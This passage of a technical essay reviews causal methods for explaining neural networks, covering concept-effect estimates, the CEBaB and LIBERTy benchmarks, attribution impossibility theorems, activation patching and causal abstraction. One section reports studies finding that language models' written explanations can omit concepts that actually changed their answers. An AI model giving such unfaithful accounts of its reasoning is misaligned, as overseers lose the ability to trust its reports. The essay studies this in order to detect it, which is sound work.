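They also describe their method of separating the two kinds of influence as an approximation, because the standard analysis doesn't suit outcomes with so many dimensions. The shuffling itself may account for some of the widening gap. A saliency method usually uses a prediction only to choose which class to explain. If accurate networks tend to choose the same class for a picture, shuffling their predictions will often leave the class, and therefore the map, unchanged. The identity explanation copies the exact probabilities, so shuffling always affects it. The gap could then widen among accurate networks even if their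 maps were good.

An explanation also probably should not depend on the prediction alone. In the clinic with two identical columns, a program that reads the first column and one that reads the second give every patient the same result, but a good explanation would name the column each program reads. Similarly, networks trained with different settings can learn different ways to reach the same answer. Karimi and colleagues leave the weights out of their main causal graph, so the "direct" influence of the settings on the saliency map includes any influence that passes through the weights. Adebayo and colleagues wanted maps to depend on the weights. Karimi and colleagues' experiment shows that saliency maps vary for reasons other than the prediction, but it does not show whether those reasons are irrelevant or part of how the network works.

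### The effect of a concept

These tests compare whole heatmaps and don't reveal whether a particular claim about a network is true. A claim such as "the network uses colour" is easier to check, because someone can change the colour. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

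where I is the image and C is 1 if the concept is present. The intervention changes what the picture shows and leaves everything else about it alone.

In one example, each picture contains one bar, which the network must classify as horizontal or vertical. Of the horizontal bars, 90% are red, compared with 10% of the vertical bars, and the rest are green. With 1,000 bars of each orientation, there are 1,000 red bars, of which 900 are horizontal. A perfect network therefore classifies 90% of red bars and 10% of green bars as horizontal, and comparing these rates suggests that colour has an effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But repainting a bar doesn't change its classification, so the causal effect of colour is 0.

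Goyal and colleagues trained a network on such pictures and found that it did ignore the colour. A popular method called TCAV nevertheless gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a concept, then counts how many pictures would get a higher output if their activations moved that way. It ignores how much higher, so a score of 1.0 needn't mean a large effect, but here colour had no effect at all. Colour only correlates with the network's output, whereas editing gene B in the plant example did change the model's output.

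When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical ones were red, the network did start to use colour. The true effect was 0.58, while the plain comparison and TCAV both gave 1.00.

Removing a beard or a bicycle from a photograph is harder than repainting a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to draw pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept being tested. When the model drew both pictures from scratch, the estimated effect was 0.59 for the bars and 0.65 for an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers, compared with true effects of 0.58 and 0.69. When it started from an existing picture and drew only the altered version, the estimates fell to 0.30 and 0.35, about half the true values. The generative model also learns from biased pictures, so it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest first testing the method on a concept that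 must matter, such as the label itself, and on one that can't, such as a random mark. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are unreliable, but passing both doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

### Reviews with one thing changed

With text, people can make the changes themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed and the rest stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and a review could be positive, negative or silent about each. In one of their illustrations, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." is edited to describe the lobster as terrible. The collection has 15,089 texts, and five people checked each one and gave it a star rating.

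The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions of a review is the effect of the changed aspect on that model. An explanation method is given only the original and has to estimate the effect. The ratings also allow the model to be compared with people. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and those of BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.90. For service the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the change in service affected BERT's ratings more than people's.

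Abraham and colleagues scored the methods on how far they missed the direction of the effect (0 is perfect, 1 means no relation) and how far they missed its size. These are the results for BERT with five-star ratings:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Finds another review with the desired aspects and compares the outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 |
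| INLP | Removes the concept from the network's internal activations | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the output from the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Plain comparison | Averages outputs over reviews with and without the concept | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to lose the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along a concept's direction | 1.00 | 0.78 |
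| ConceptSHAP | Calculates Shapley values for concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Takes the difference between two random predictions | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Matching was meant as a simple baseline, and hardly any method beat it. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than guessing at the direction.

The comparison was not quite fair to TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which give the same estimate whether the food gets better or worse and so can't be right about both changes. Matching and the S-Learner take the direction of the change into account. Still, a user who wants to know what would happen if the food improved needs a method that does this.

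The human standard is also inexact. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and most of these pairs received overall ratings within one star of each other. A one-star difference is small compared with the effect of food but about as large as the effect of service.

### Benchmarks for large language models

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations describing a small invented world with at least eight concepts, such as an applicant's gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then turns each set of concept values into a text of at least 300 words. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate the rest with the same noise terms, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text. They keep the outline and the personality invented for the text's author the same, and switch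 off randomness in the writing.

They built three sets of texts in this way: personal statements from job applicants, posts by people describing their symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. They then tested eight explanation methods on five models, including GPT-4o itself. For each method, they measured the error in its estimated effects and how often it correctly identified which of two changes would affect the output more, where guessing would be right about half the time.

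A form of matching did best again. It trains a separate small network on the task and uses that network's internal representation to find similar texts. Its average error was 0.34, and it ordered 74% of the comparisons correctly. It did better for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the task (0.16 and 88%), than for GPT-4o (0.48 and 70%). When a language model was asked to write the counterfactual text, the error was 0.55 and 49% of the comparisons were ordered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

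That last result was surprising because language models had written very good counterfactuals for the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that the models are good at imitating how a person would edit a short review, which was the standard there, whereas counterfactuals in the invented worlds have to match what the equations imply. Changing an applicant's gender may also change their education and experience, and the output of a model that doesn't use gender would still respond to those changes. As with causal Shapley values, the answer then depends on the causal graph as well as the model.

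Mistakes about the order could matter in an audit. The three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's judgements of applicants were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor who relied on it would have overlooked race.

Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o reacts weakly to demographic concepts, and suggest that its developers trained it to do so. Its judgements of applicants moved by 0.36 when age changed, compared with 0.91 for the effect built into the data. But GPT-4o was never trained on these data, so it had no reason to reproduce the built-in effects. In the nurse interviews, however, its reaction to race (0.72) was stronger than any other model's and exceeded the built-in effect (0.48). All five models are small or outdated, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

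Language models can also produce written explanations of their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks these explanations by removing or replacing a concept in a question and estimating how much the answer changes. It then compares this effect with how often the model's explanations mention the concept. The questions come from a test of social bias and from medical exams. In a spot check on the bias questions, the explanations typically named the same concepts after a replacement as before. An explanation can sound reasonable while omitting a concept that changed the answer, and a reader would need a comparison like this one to detect the omission.

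### When nobody can run the experiment

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose a method for auditors who have a model's past predictions but can't run the model. People label each input picture with features they can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. The FCI algorithm, which unlike the PC algorithm allows for hidden common causes, then searches for a causal graph that connects these features to the model's predictions. The researchers constrain the search so that a prediction can't change what is in the picture. For each feature, the graph can show that the feature causes the prediction, that a hidden factor affects both, or that the data can't rule out either.

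They demonstrated the idea on simulated pictures of bars, circles and rectangles. The probability of a "yes" label was 38% with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 88% with only the bar, 78% with only the circle and 98% with both. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles correlated with "yes" without affecting it. A network trained on the pixels of 5,000 pictures reached 81% accuracy. They then left circles out of the list of features to simulate an overlooked cause. FCI still identified the vertical bar as a possible cause of the network's answers, and it attributed the correlation with rectangles to a hidden variable.

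In the first of two tests on real pictures, a network sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data, and it most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as possible causes of the network's predictions. They compared these results with heatmaps from LIME and SHAP, which highlighted parts of the bird. A highlighted wing doesn't show whether its shape or its pattern mattered, because both are in the same place.

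The other test used 239 chest X-rays and a network that detected pneumonia. FCI picked out three findings that are common in pneumonia, including fluid around the lungs. The way the X-rays were chosen makes this result less reassuring than Sani and colleagues say. The healthy half came from patients whose reports mentioned no findings at all, so all seven findings on the list could occur only among the pneumonia patients. Any finding common among those patients would therefore have correlated strongly with the network's predictions.

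Sani and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct explanation for the bird or X-ray results. They propose checking such results by altering the pictures, and describe two cases where people did this. Dermatologists compared photographs of skin with and without violet markings and found that the markings affected whether a commercial program diagnosed cancer. In the other case, Google's image service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand, the label changed to "monocular". This shows that the label depended on the colour of those pixels, though one altered picture can't establish a general bias.

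### What the scores leave open

Feature attributions are supposed to make such experiments unnecessary. A user who sees a positive score for income may conclude that a higher income would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods this conclusion can be no better than a guess.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

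The plant example shows why these properties don't help. The model a + b gives gene A a score of 2 when its activity is 12 and the baseline is 10. In a second model, gene A's contribution rises from 10 to 13 as its activity goes from 10 to 11, and then falls by 1 for each further unit. At 12 the contribution is 12, as in the first model, so the score is also 12 − 10 = 2. But raising the activity to 13 increases the first model's prediction by a centimetre and lowers the second's by the same amount.

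Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both, provided that the class of models includes functions made of a few straight pieces and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks easily meet the first condition. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output would rise or fall. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 70% of the time, it cannot be guaranteed to recognise falling ones more than 30% of the time. Ignoring the score and answering "rising" at random 70% of the time would do as well.

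The same holds for whether the output depends on a feature at all. A feature's score can be zero even where the model's curve is steep, if the curve happens to return to the baseline's level at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

A guarantee has to hold for every model, including unusual ones, so a method without a guarantee might still work on the models that engineers train. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score and the slope have different signs between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, both at predicting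 whether the output would rise and at finding the features it was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method performed close to guessing on images.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here has to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. In the clinic example, an engineer who trains the program twice may get one version that uses the first column and one that uses the second. A faithful ranking would differ between the versions, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Declaring the two columns tied avoids this conflict.

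The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover every case. If the model is linear, the scores do reveal how the output responds. If the change is extremely small, the plain gradient gives the right answer, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because gradients aren't complete. The theorem also doesn't apply to conditional Shapley values, which aren't linear because correlated features share credit, but that is no reason to expect them to do better. Anyone who can run the model can also make the change and observe the output. In the plant example, running each model once at an activity of 13 shows the response that can't be determined from the scores of 2. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach whenever the user has a definite question. It needs more runs as the number of features and combinations grows, and the user has to decide which changes are worth trying.

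## Causal explanations of a network's internal components

A trained network is a structural causal model in which an equation sets each neuron's value from the neurons that feed it, and engineers know every equation. Someone who can run the network can also stop it halfway, overwrite any neuron's value and let it finish. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks "completely closed and controlled systems". They have no unmeasured variable like the regulator Z in the plant example.

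In the 2026 position paper, Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs, as exact causal discovery on a graph with too many nodes for people to understand. Researchers therefore look for a much smaller description that still predicts the effects of interventions.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Their basic experiment is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, a researcher takes these steps:

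1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, the values that its components compute.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Everything after that component computes as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
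5. Repeat this for every other component of interest.

The second prompt determines which parts of the network the experiment can find. Using activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts that handle the prompt's language, but might not disturb the parts that handle the landmark.

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose a drug helps patients partly by lowering their blood pressure. The indirect effect is the change in a patient's health if they did not take the drug but their blood pressure was what it would have been with it. No doctor can arrange this, but in a network it only requires copying a number. If x and x′ are the two prompts, M is a component and y is the output, the indirect effect through M is

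y(x, do(M = M(x′))) − y(x)

Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models in 2020. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used a variant to look for facts in GPT-2 XL. They added random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as a famous building, which lowered the probability of the correct completion by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in the fifteenth of 48 layers, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

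The result depends on how the researchers damaged the input, so it does not establish that the model stores facts there. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise, the model can produce the right answer without any repair. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact this way did not help predict which layer was best for editing it.

The direction of copying matters too. Meng and colleagues copied clean activations into a damaged run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. One can also copy damaged activations into a clean run, which they call noising. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B:

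| The behaviour requires | Restoring A alone in a damaged run | Damaging A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

A researcher who tries only one direction can miss a component completely. Language models do contain spare components of the second kind, called backup heads, which take over when someone disables the usual component. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a component that normally adds 10 units to the output would seem to add only 3.

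### A cheaper estimate from gradients

Patching requires a new run for each component, and a large model has a great many. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each prompt and a single calculation of gradients:

estimated effect = ∂y/∂M · [M(x′) − M(x)]

This applies feature attribution to a network's internal components. It works like gradient times input, but uses the change in activation between the two prompts instead of the input's value.

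Attribution patching treats the slope as constant between the two activations. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a − 1) and patching moves a from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2, but the slope at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0 · 3 = 0. Going from 3 to 0, the slope is 1 and the estimate is −3, while the true effect is −2. Averaging the slope along the way, as Integrated Gradients does, gives the correct effect, ⅔ · 3 = 2, but needs more runs. Attribution patching is therefore best for choosing which components to test with actual patching, although a component with an estimate of zero may still matter.

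Attribution graphs extend such calculations to the links between a model's parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced part of the model with a trained substitute whose units are mostly inactive and easier to name. They call these units features, though they are internal to the model rather than inputs. In the graph for a given prompt, the weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The researchers hold the model's attention (which words it draws information from) fixed at its values for that prompt, which makes the connections linear. The weights of the arrows into a feature, plus a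 constant, therefore sum to the signal it receives.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested this path in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since the change should not have produced California's capital if the model had linked Dallas directly to Austin.

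The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs do not explain why the model attended to certain words. They also leave out inactive features, even though a feature can matter because it is inactive, like the unit max(0, a − 1) at a = 0.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Geiger and colleagues use the theory of causal abstraction to test claims about what a component computes. They write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network, then match each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if setting a variable always has the same effect on the algorithm's output as setting the matched part has on the network's output.

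Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b at some location L and then adds c. This algorithm returns 6 for the inputs (1, 2, 3), and its intermediate sum for (4, 5, 6) is 9. If we replace the intermediate sum in the first calculation with this 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 6), and check whether the network also returns 12. They call this swap an interchange intervention.

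One success proves little. With these particular numbers, a network that computed b + c at L would also return 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the second activation from (4, 6, 8) instead separates the possibilities:

| What the network computes at L | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
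| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Something the output does not depend on | 6 | 6 |

To confirm the hypothesis, the network and the algorithm must give the same output for every pair of inputs, and the location matched to c must pass the same kind of test. Networks rarely match an algorithm every time, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this share to measure how closely an algorithm describes a network, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure an explanation's faithfulness.

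Swapping activations can show whether information in a network affects its output, which other methods such as probing can miss. Probing trains a simple model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues construct an adder with three neurons that hold a + b, a + b + c and c. Only the second neuron feeds the output. A probe can predict a + b perfectly from the first neuron, but swapping that neuron's activation never changes the output.

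Attribution correctly gives a score of zero to a neuron that has no effect on the output, but it does not show what a neuron represents. In a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, one neuron holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2, and Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 7. The scores are correct, as Geiger and colleagues stress, but they do not show which numbers each neuron adds. Swapping activations between runs that differ only in the first number would show this, because only the activation of the neuron holding 3 + 4 would change.

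Geiger and colleagues then tested a real network, a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 88.5% of the time on a hard test, compared with 46.3% for an older type of network. They compared the network with an algorithm that works out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines these relations into an answer. At each candidate location, they tried swaps for all million ordered combinations of two examples from a set of 1,000 sentence pairs. For almost every step of the algorithm, they found a sizeable group of examples within which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. The groups were much smaller for the older network. Probes found information about the phrases nearly everywhere, but swaps changed the answer as predicted in only a few places.

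The result is weaker than a match with the whole algorithm, because each step was tested separately and held for only some examples. It is also less surprising than it seems, because the training data included the correct relation for each pair of phrases as extra examples, which in effect taught BERT the algorithm's intermediate results before the tests. Without those extra examples, accuracy fell to 54.5%.

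### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

A network can spread a quantity across several neurons. For example, if one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q, then p is half their sum. A later method, distributed alignment search, therefore learns how to combine a layer's neurons into new variables before swapping their values. It adjusts the combination so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The original version allows only linear combinations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones.

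Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs that task, which makes the test uninformative. Their main assumptions, which real networks seem to meet approximately, are that every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer and that every output can be produced by some pattern in each layer.

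For example, suppose a layer of the adder contains meaningless numbers that differ for each input. A flexible enough mapping can convert the numbers for (1, 2, 3) into "a + b = 3, c = 3". After a swap changes a + b to 9, the mapping converts the result back into numbers that make the rest of the network output 12, so the swap succeeds even though the mapping has done the addition.

Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained language models with random weights. Non-linear mappings also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. Linear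 mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

The scores were not perfect in every test. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared while the mapping was being learned. In another task, accuracy for one of the three algorithms never rose much above 50% with any mapping tested, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger mapping would have succeeded.

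A high score therefore means little unless the mapping is simple, works on new data and fails on an untrained copy of the network. Restricting the mapping to linear combinations makes it harder for the mapping to learn the task itself, but it assumes that the network represents quantities linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also have learned some of the task.

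### Many explanations for one small network

Several explanations can pass even without a flexible mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build this function from simpler steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

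First they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

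As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks can be interpreted in fewer ways.

These counts exaggerate the conflict. Two circuits can both be sufficient because the network has redundant parts, just as either A or B was enough in the earlier table. Both findings are then true, and the only mistake would be to call one of them *the* mechanism. The conflict is more serious when the same neurons support different logical readings. This happens partly because exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a neuron's activations can be divided into "on" and "off" in several ways that all fit. A language model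 receives far more varied inputs, which should rule out many readings, but it also has far more components. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks may not be representative, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct one behaviour and can check the result. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden line of reasoning, if one valid explanation includes that reasoning and another does not.

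### States that never occur in ordinary use

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. The crudest method, zero ablation, sets a component's activations to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation takes a model outside its normal range by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer copying activations from another prompt because this tends to keep the model closer to its ordinary states.

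Copied activations can still form combinations that never occur in ordinary runs. Suppose two components, m₁ and m₂, always have equal values in ordinary runs, and a later unit computes max(0, m₁ − m₂), so it always outputs 0. If both components are 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, copying only m₁ from the second run into the first makes the unit output 3 − 1 = 2. This may change the model's answer, although the unit never affects the answer in ordinary runs.

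Critics of distributed alignment search raised a similar problem in 2023. They argued that its swaps can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent how the network works. Its developers replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still help to predict and control the model. Both sides can be right because, as with the clinic's formula 11x₁ − 10x₂, a pathway can be part of the program without explaining the model's past answers. Checking how often a pathway is active on ordinary inputs would help to distinguish dormant pathways from those the model ordinarily uses.

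### Which evidence supports which claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, uses Pearl's ladder to sort out such disputes. Its main example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses. | Refusal can be predicted from this layer. | The layer computes refusal. |
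| Intervention | Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses. | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts. | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new tricks for getting round refusals. |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change to the activations would have led it to refuse. | The change would have worked in this case. | The change would work for other requests. |

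Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. The evidence may come from too low a level, as when someone concludes that a model uses some information because a probe can decode it. Or it may come from the right level but fit several explanations equally well, as with the exclusive-or circuits. Running more experiments of the same kind does not solve either problem.

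However, they are too strict about counterfactuals. They argue that activation patching usually supports only claims about interventions, and that a counterfactual needs an additional structural model specifying what stays fixed. This is right for a patient, because nobody can repeat the illness, but a network is its own structural model. If we rerun it on the same prompt with the same random choices and change one activation, everything else that could affect the answer stays fixed, and the new output is the counterfactual. Karimi similarly treats the input as the background condition that stays fixed during a run. The objection is stronger when the counterfactual concerns a concept. We need to know which activations represent harmfulness before we can say what the model would have answered "if it had not represented the request as harmful".

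Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers overstate their results. Of the 185 they could score, 99 (53.5%) used language that can be read as claiming more than the method supports. Typical examples were "encodes" after a probe, or "the circuit" after a patching experiment.

This figure measures possible misreadings more than actual errors. The study counts "may encode" as if it were "encodes", and treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can find the information. When Joshi and colleagues excused the cases that rested purely on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. Language models classified the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately on each claim's strength. The papers were also not a random sample.

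They propose to address the second problem by applying causal representation learning to a layer's activations instead of to pixels or words. One method trains on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale. As with the lamp and the ball, it can't separate concepts that always change together, such as tone and topic.

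Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Researchers can distinguish parts of a model only as far as the changes they can make or observe allow. The level of detail they need depends on their purpose. Steering a model's answers by shifting its activations may require identifying only the group of variables that carries a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variables.

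This is a better standard than asking whether a feature is easy to name, but it is still mostly a research programme. Existing methods struggled even with Gamella and colleagues' optical experiment, and nobody has a list of the true variables in a language model to check the results against. Joshi and colleagues also point out that a uniquely recovered variable may play no part in the model's computation, and that testing whether it does requires changing the variable and running the model again.

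## Does every explanation need a causal model?

Researchers in explainable AI disagree so widely about methods, and about how to test them, that they now write surveys of surveys. Many attribute this disagreement to the lack of a correct explanation to compare others with. In the 2026 position paper, Karimi replies that there is a correct explanation, the causal model of whatever system the question is about, and that explainable AI is therefore "causality in disguise".

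Karimi reduces the field to six questions and matches them to the three levels of Pearl's ladder:

| Question | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Data | Association |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | Data | Association |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Model | Intervention |
| How do its internal mechanisms work? | Model | Intervention |
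| Why did the model make this decision for this input? | Decision | Counterfactual |
| Why would the decision have differed for another input? | Decision | Counterfactual |

The question about underlying factors seems to be on the wrong level, since associations alone can't reveal what generates the data.

### Two theorems

Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches the true structural causal model's prediction. The first theorem is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions if it has no causal loops and no unmeasured confounders. The proof follows the steps we used for the 25 cm plant: work out the noise, change an equation and recalculate. The second theorem is that the true model is necessary. Anyone using a model that differs from it in even one equation, or in the distribution of the noise, will get at least one of the six questions wrong.

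The second theorem adds little to its premises. Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the questions, and defines the true model's answers as the accurate ones. It follows directly that a wrong model gives at least one inaccurate answer. Someone who doubts that a good explanation has to match the true causal model will reject the definition, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

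The assumption can also fail. Suppose we replace + U_Y with − U_Y in the equation for plant height. The noise is normally distributed around zero, so the new model fits the same data, predicts the same result for every knock-out, and still gives 13 cm for the 25 cm plant without gene A. Under the theorem, the new model would be wrong, although its predictions never differ from the true model's. Karimi could treat the two as one model in different notation, but then the theorem would mean only that a model whose answers are all correct gives the same answers as the true model.

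The theorem also concerns answering all six questions perfectly. A breeder who wants to know whether knocking out gene B would make plants shorter has only one question, and a field trial could answer it without any equations.

Having the true causal model of a network isn't sufficient for understanding it. Engineers already have that model for any network they build, so by the first theorem they can answer the questions about how it works and why it made a decision. In a sense they can, by running the network, but they still don't understand it. Karimi accepts that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use. The theorem doesn't help with that translation, which is most of the work of explaining a network.

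### One model for the program and the world?

Karimi distinguishes the program from the causal model of the world, and says that questions about a network's weights concern the program, while questions about bias in society concern the causal model. But the theorems refer to a single true model of the process that generated the data, and the proofs include the program's inputs, hidden layers and outputs among that model's variables.

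For the plants, such a combined model contains the equations for the genes and height, two input fields that copy the genes' activity, and the program a + b. Its two outcomes are the height and the predicted height. Knocking out gene B leaves the average height at 20 cm but lowers the average prediction from 20 cm to 10 cm. Both results are right, so anyone asking about the effect on "the output" has to say which outcome they mean.

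The proof that explanations need a causal model conflates explaining the program with explaining height. Karimi warns that hidden confounders and reverse causation could prevent us from learning how the program turns inputs into outputs. These are obstacles to explaining height, but not to explaining the program, because engineers know the program's half of the combined model exactly.

### An ideal to approximate

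Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are true by definition, and replies that they set an ideal. Prediction researchers have a similar ideal in the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on a given problem. They rarely know what it is, but they try to approximate it. Karimi argues that an explicit target would likewise let explanation researchers measure progress instead of adding yet another method.

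The comparison is only partly apt. Engineers can rank two classifiers by counting their errors on new cases, without knowing the best possible classifier. To rank two causal explanations, they need to know what happens under interventions. They can find this out easily for a program, but it may take years of experiments for a disease or an economy.

The theorems also don't show that a nearly correct causal model gives nearly correct answers. Karimi lists whether it does as an open question. The argument for partial knowledge relies instead on Schölkopf's principle of independent mechanisms. If a change in conditions usually affects only one mechanism, explanations based on the others should still hold. This is plausible, but advice based on slightly wrong equations can fail badly, as some tests of algorithmic recourse showed.

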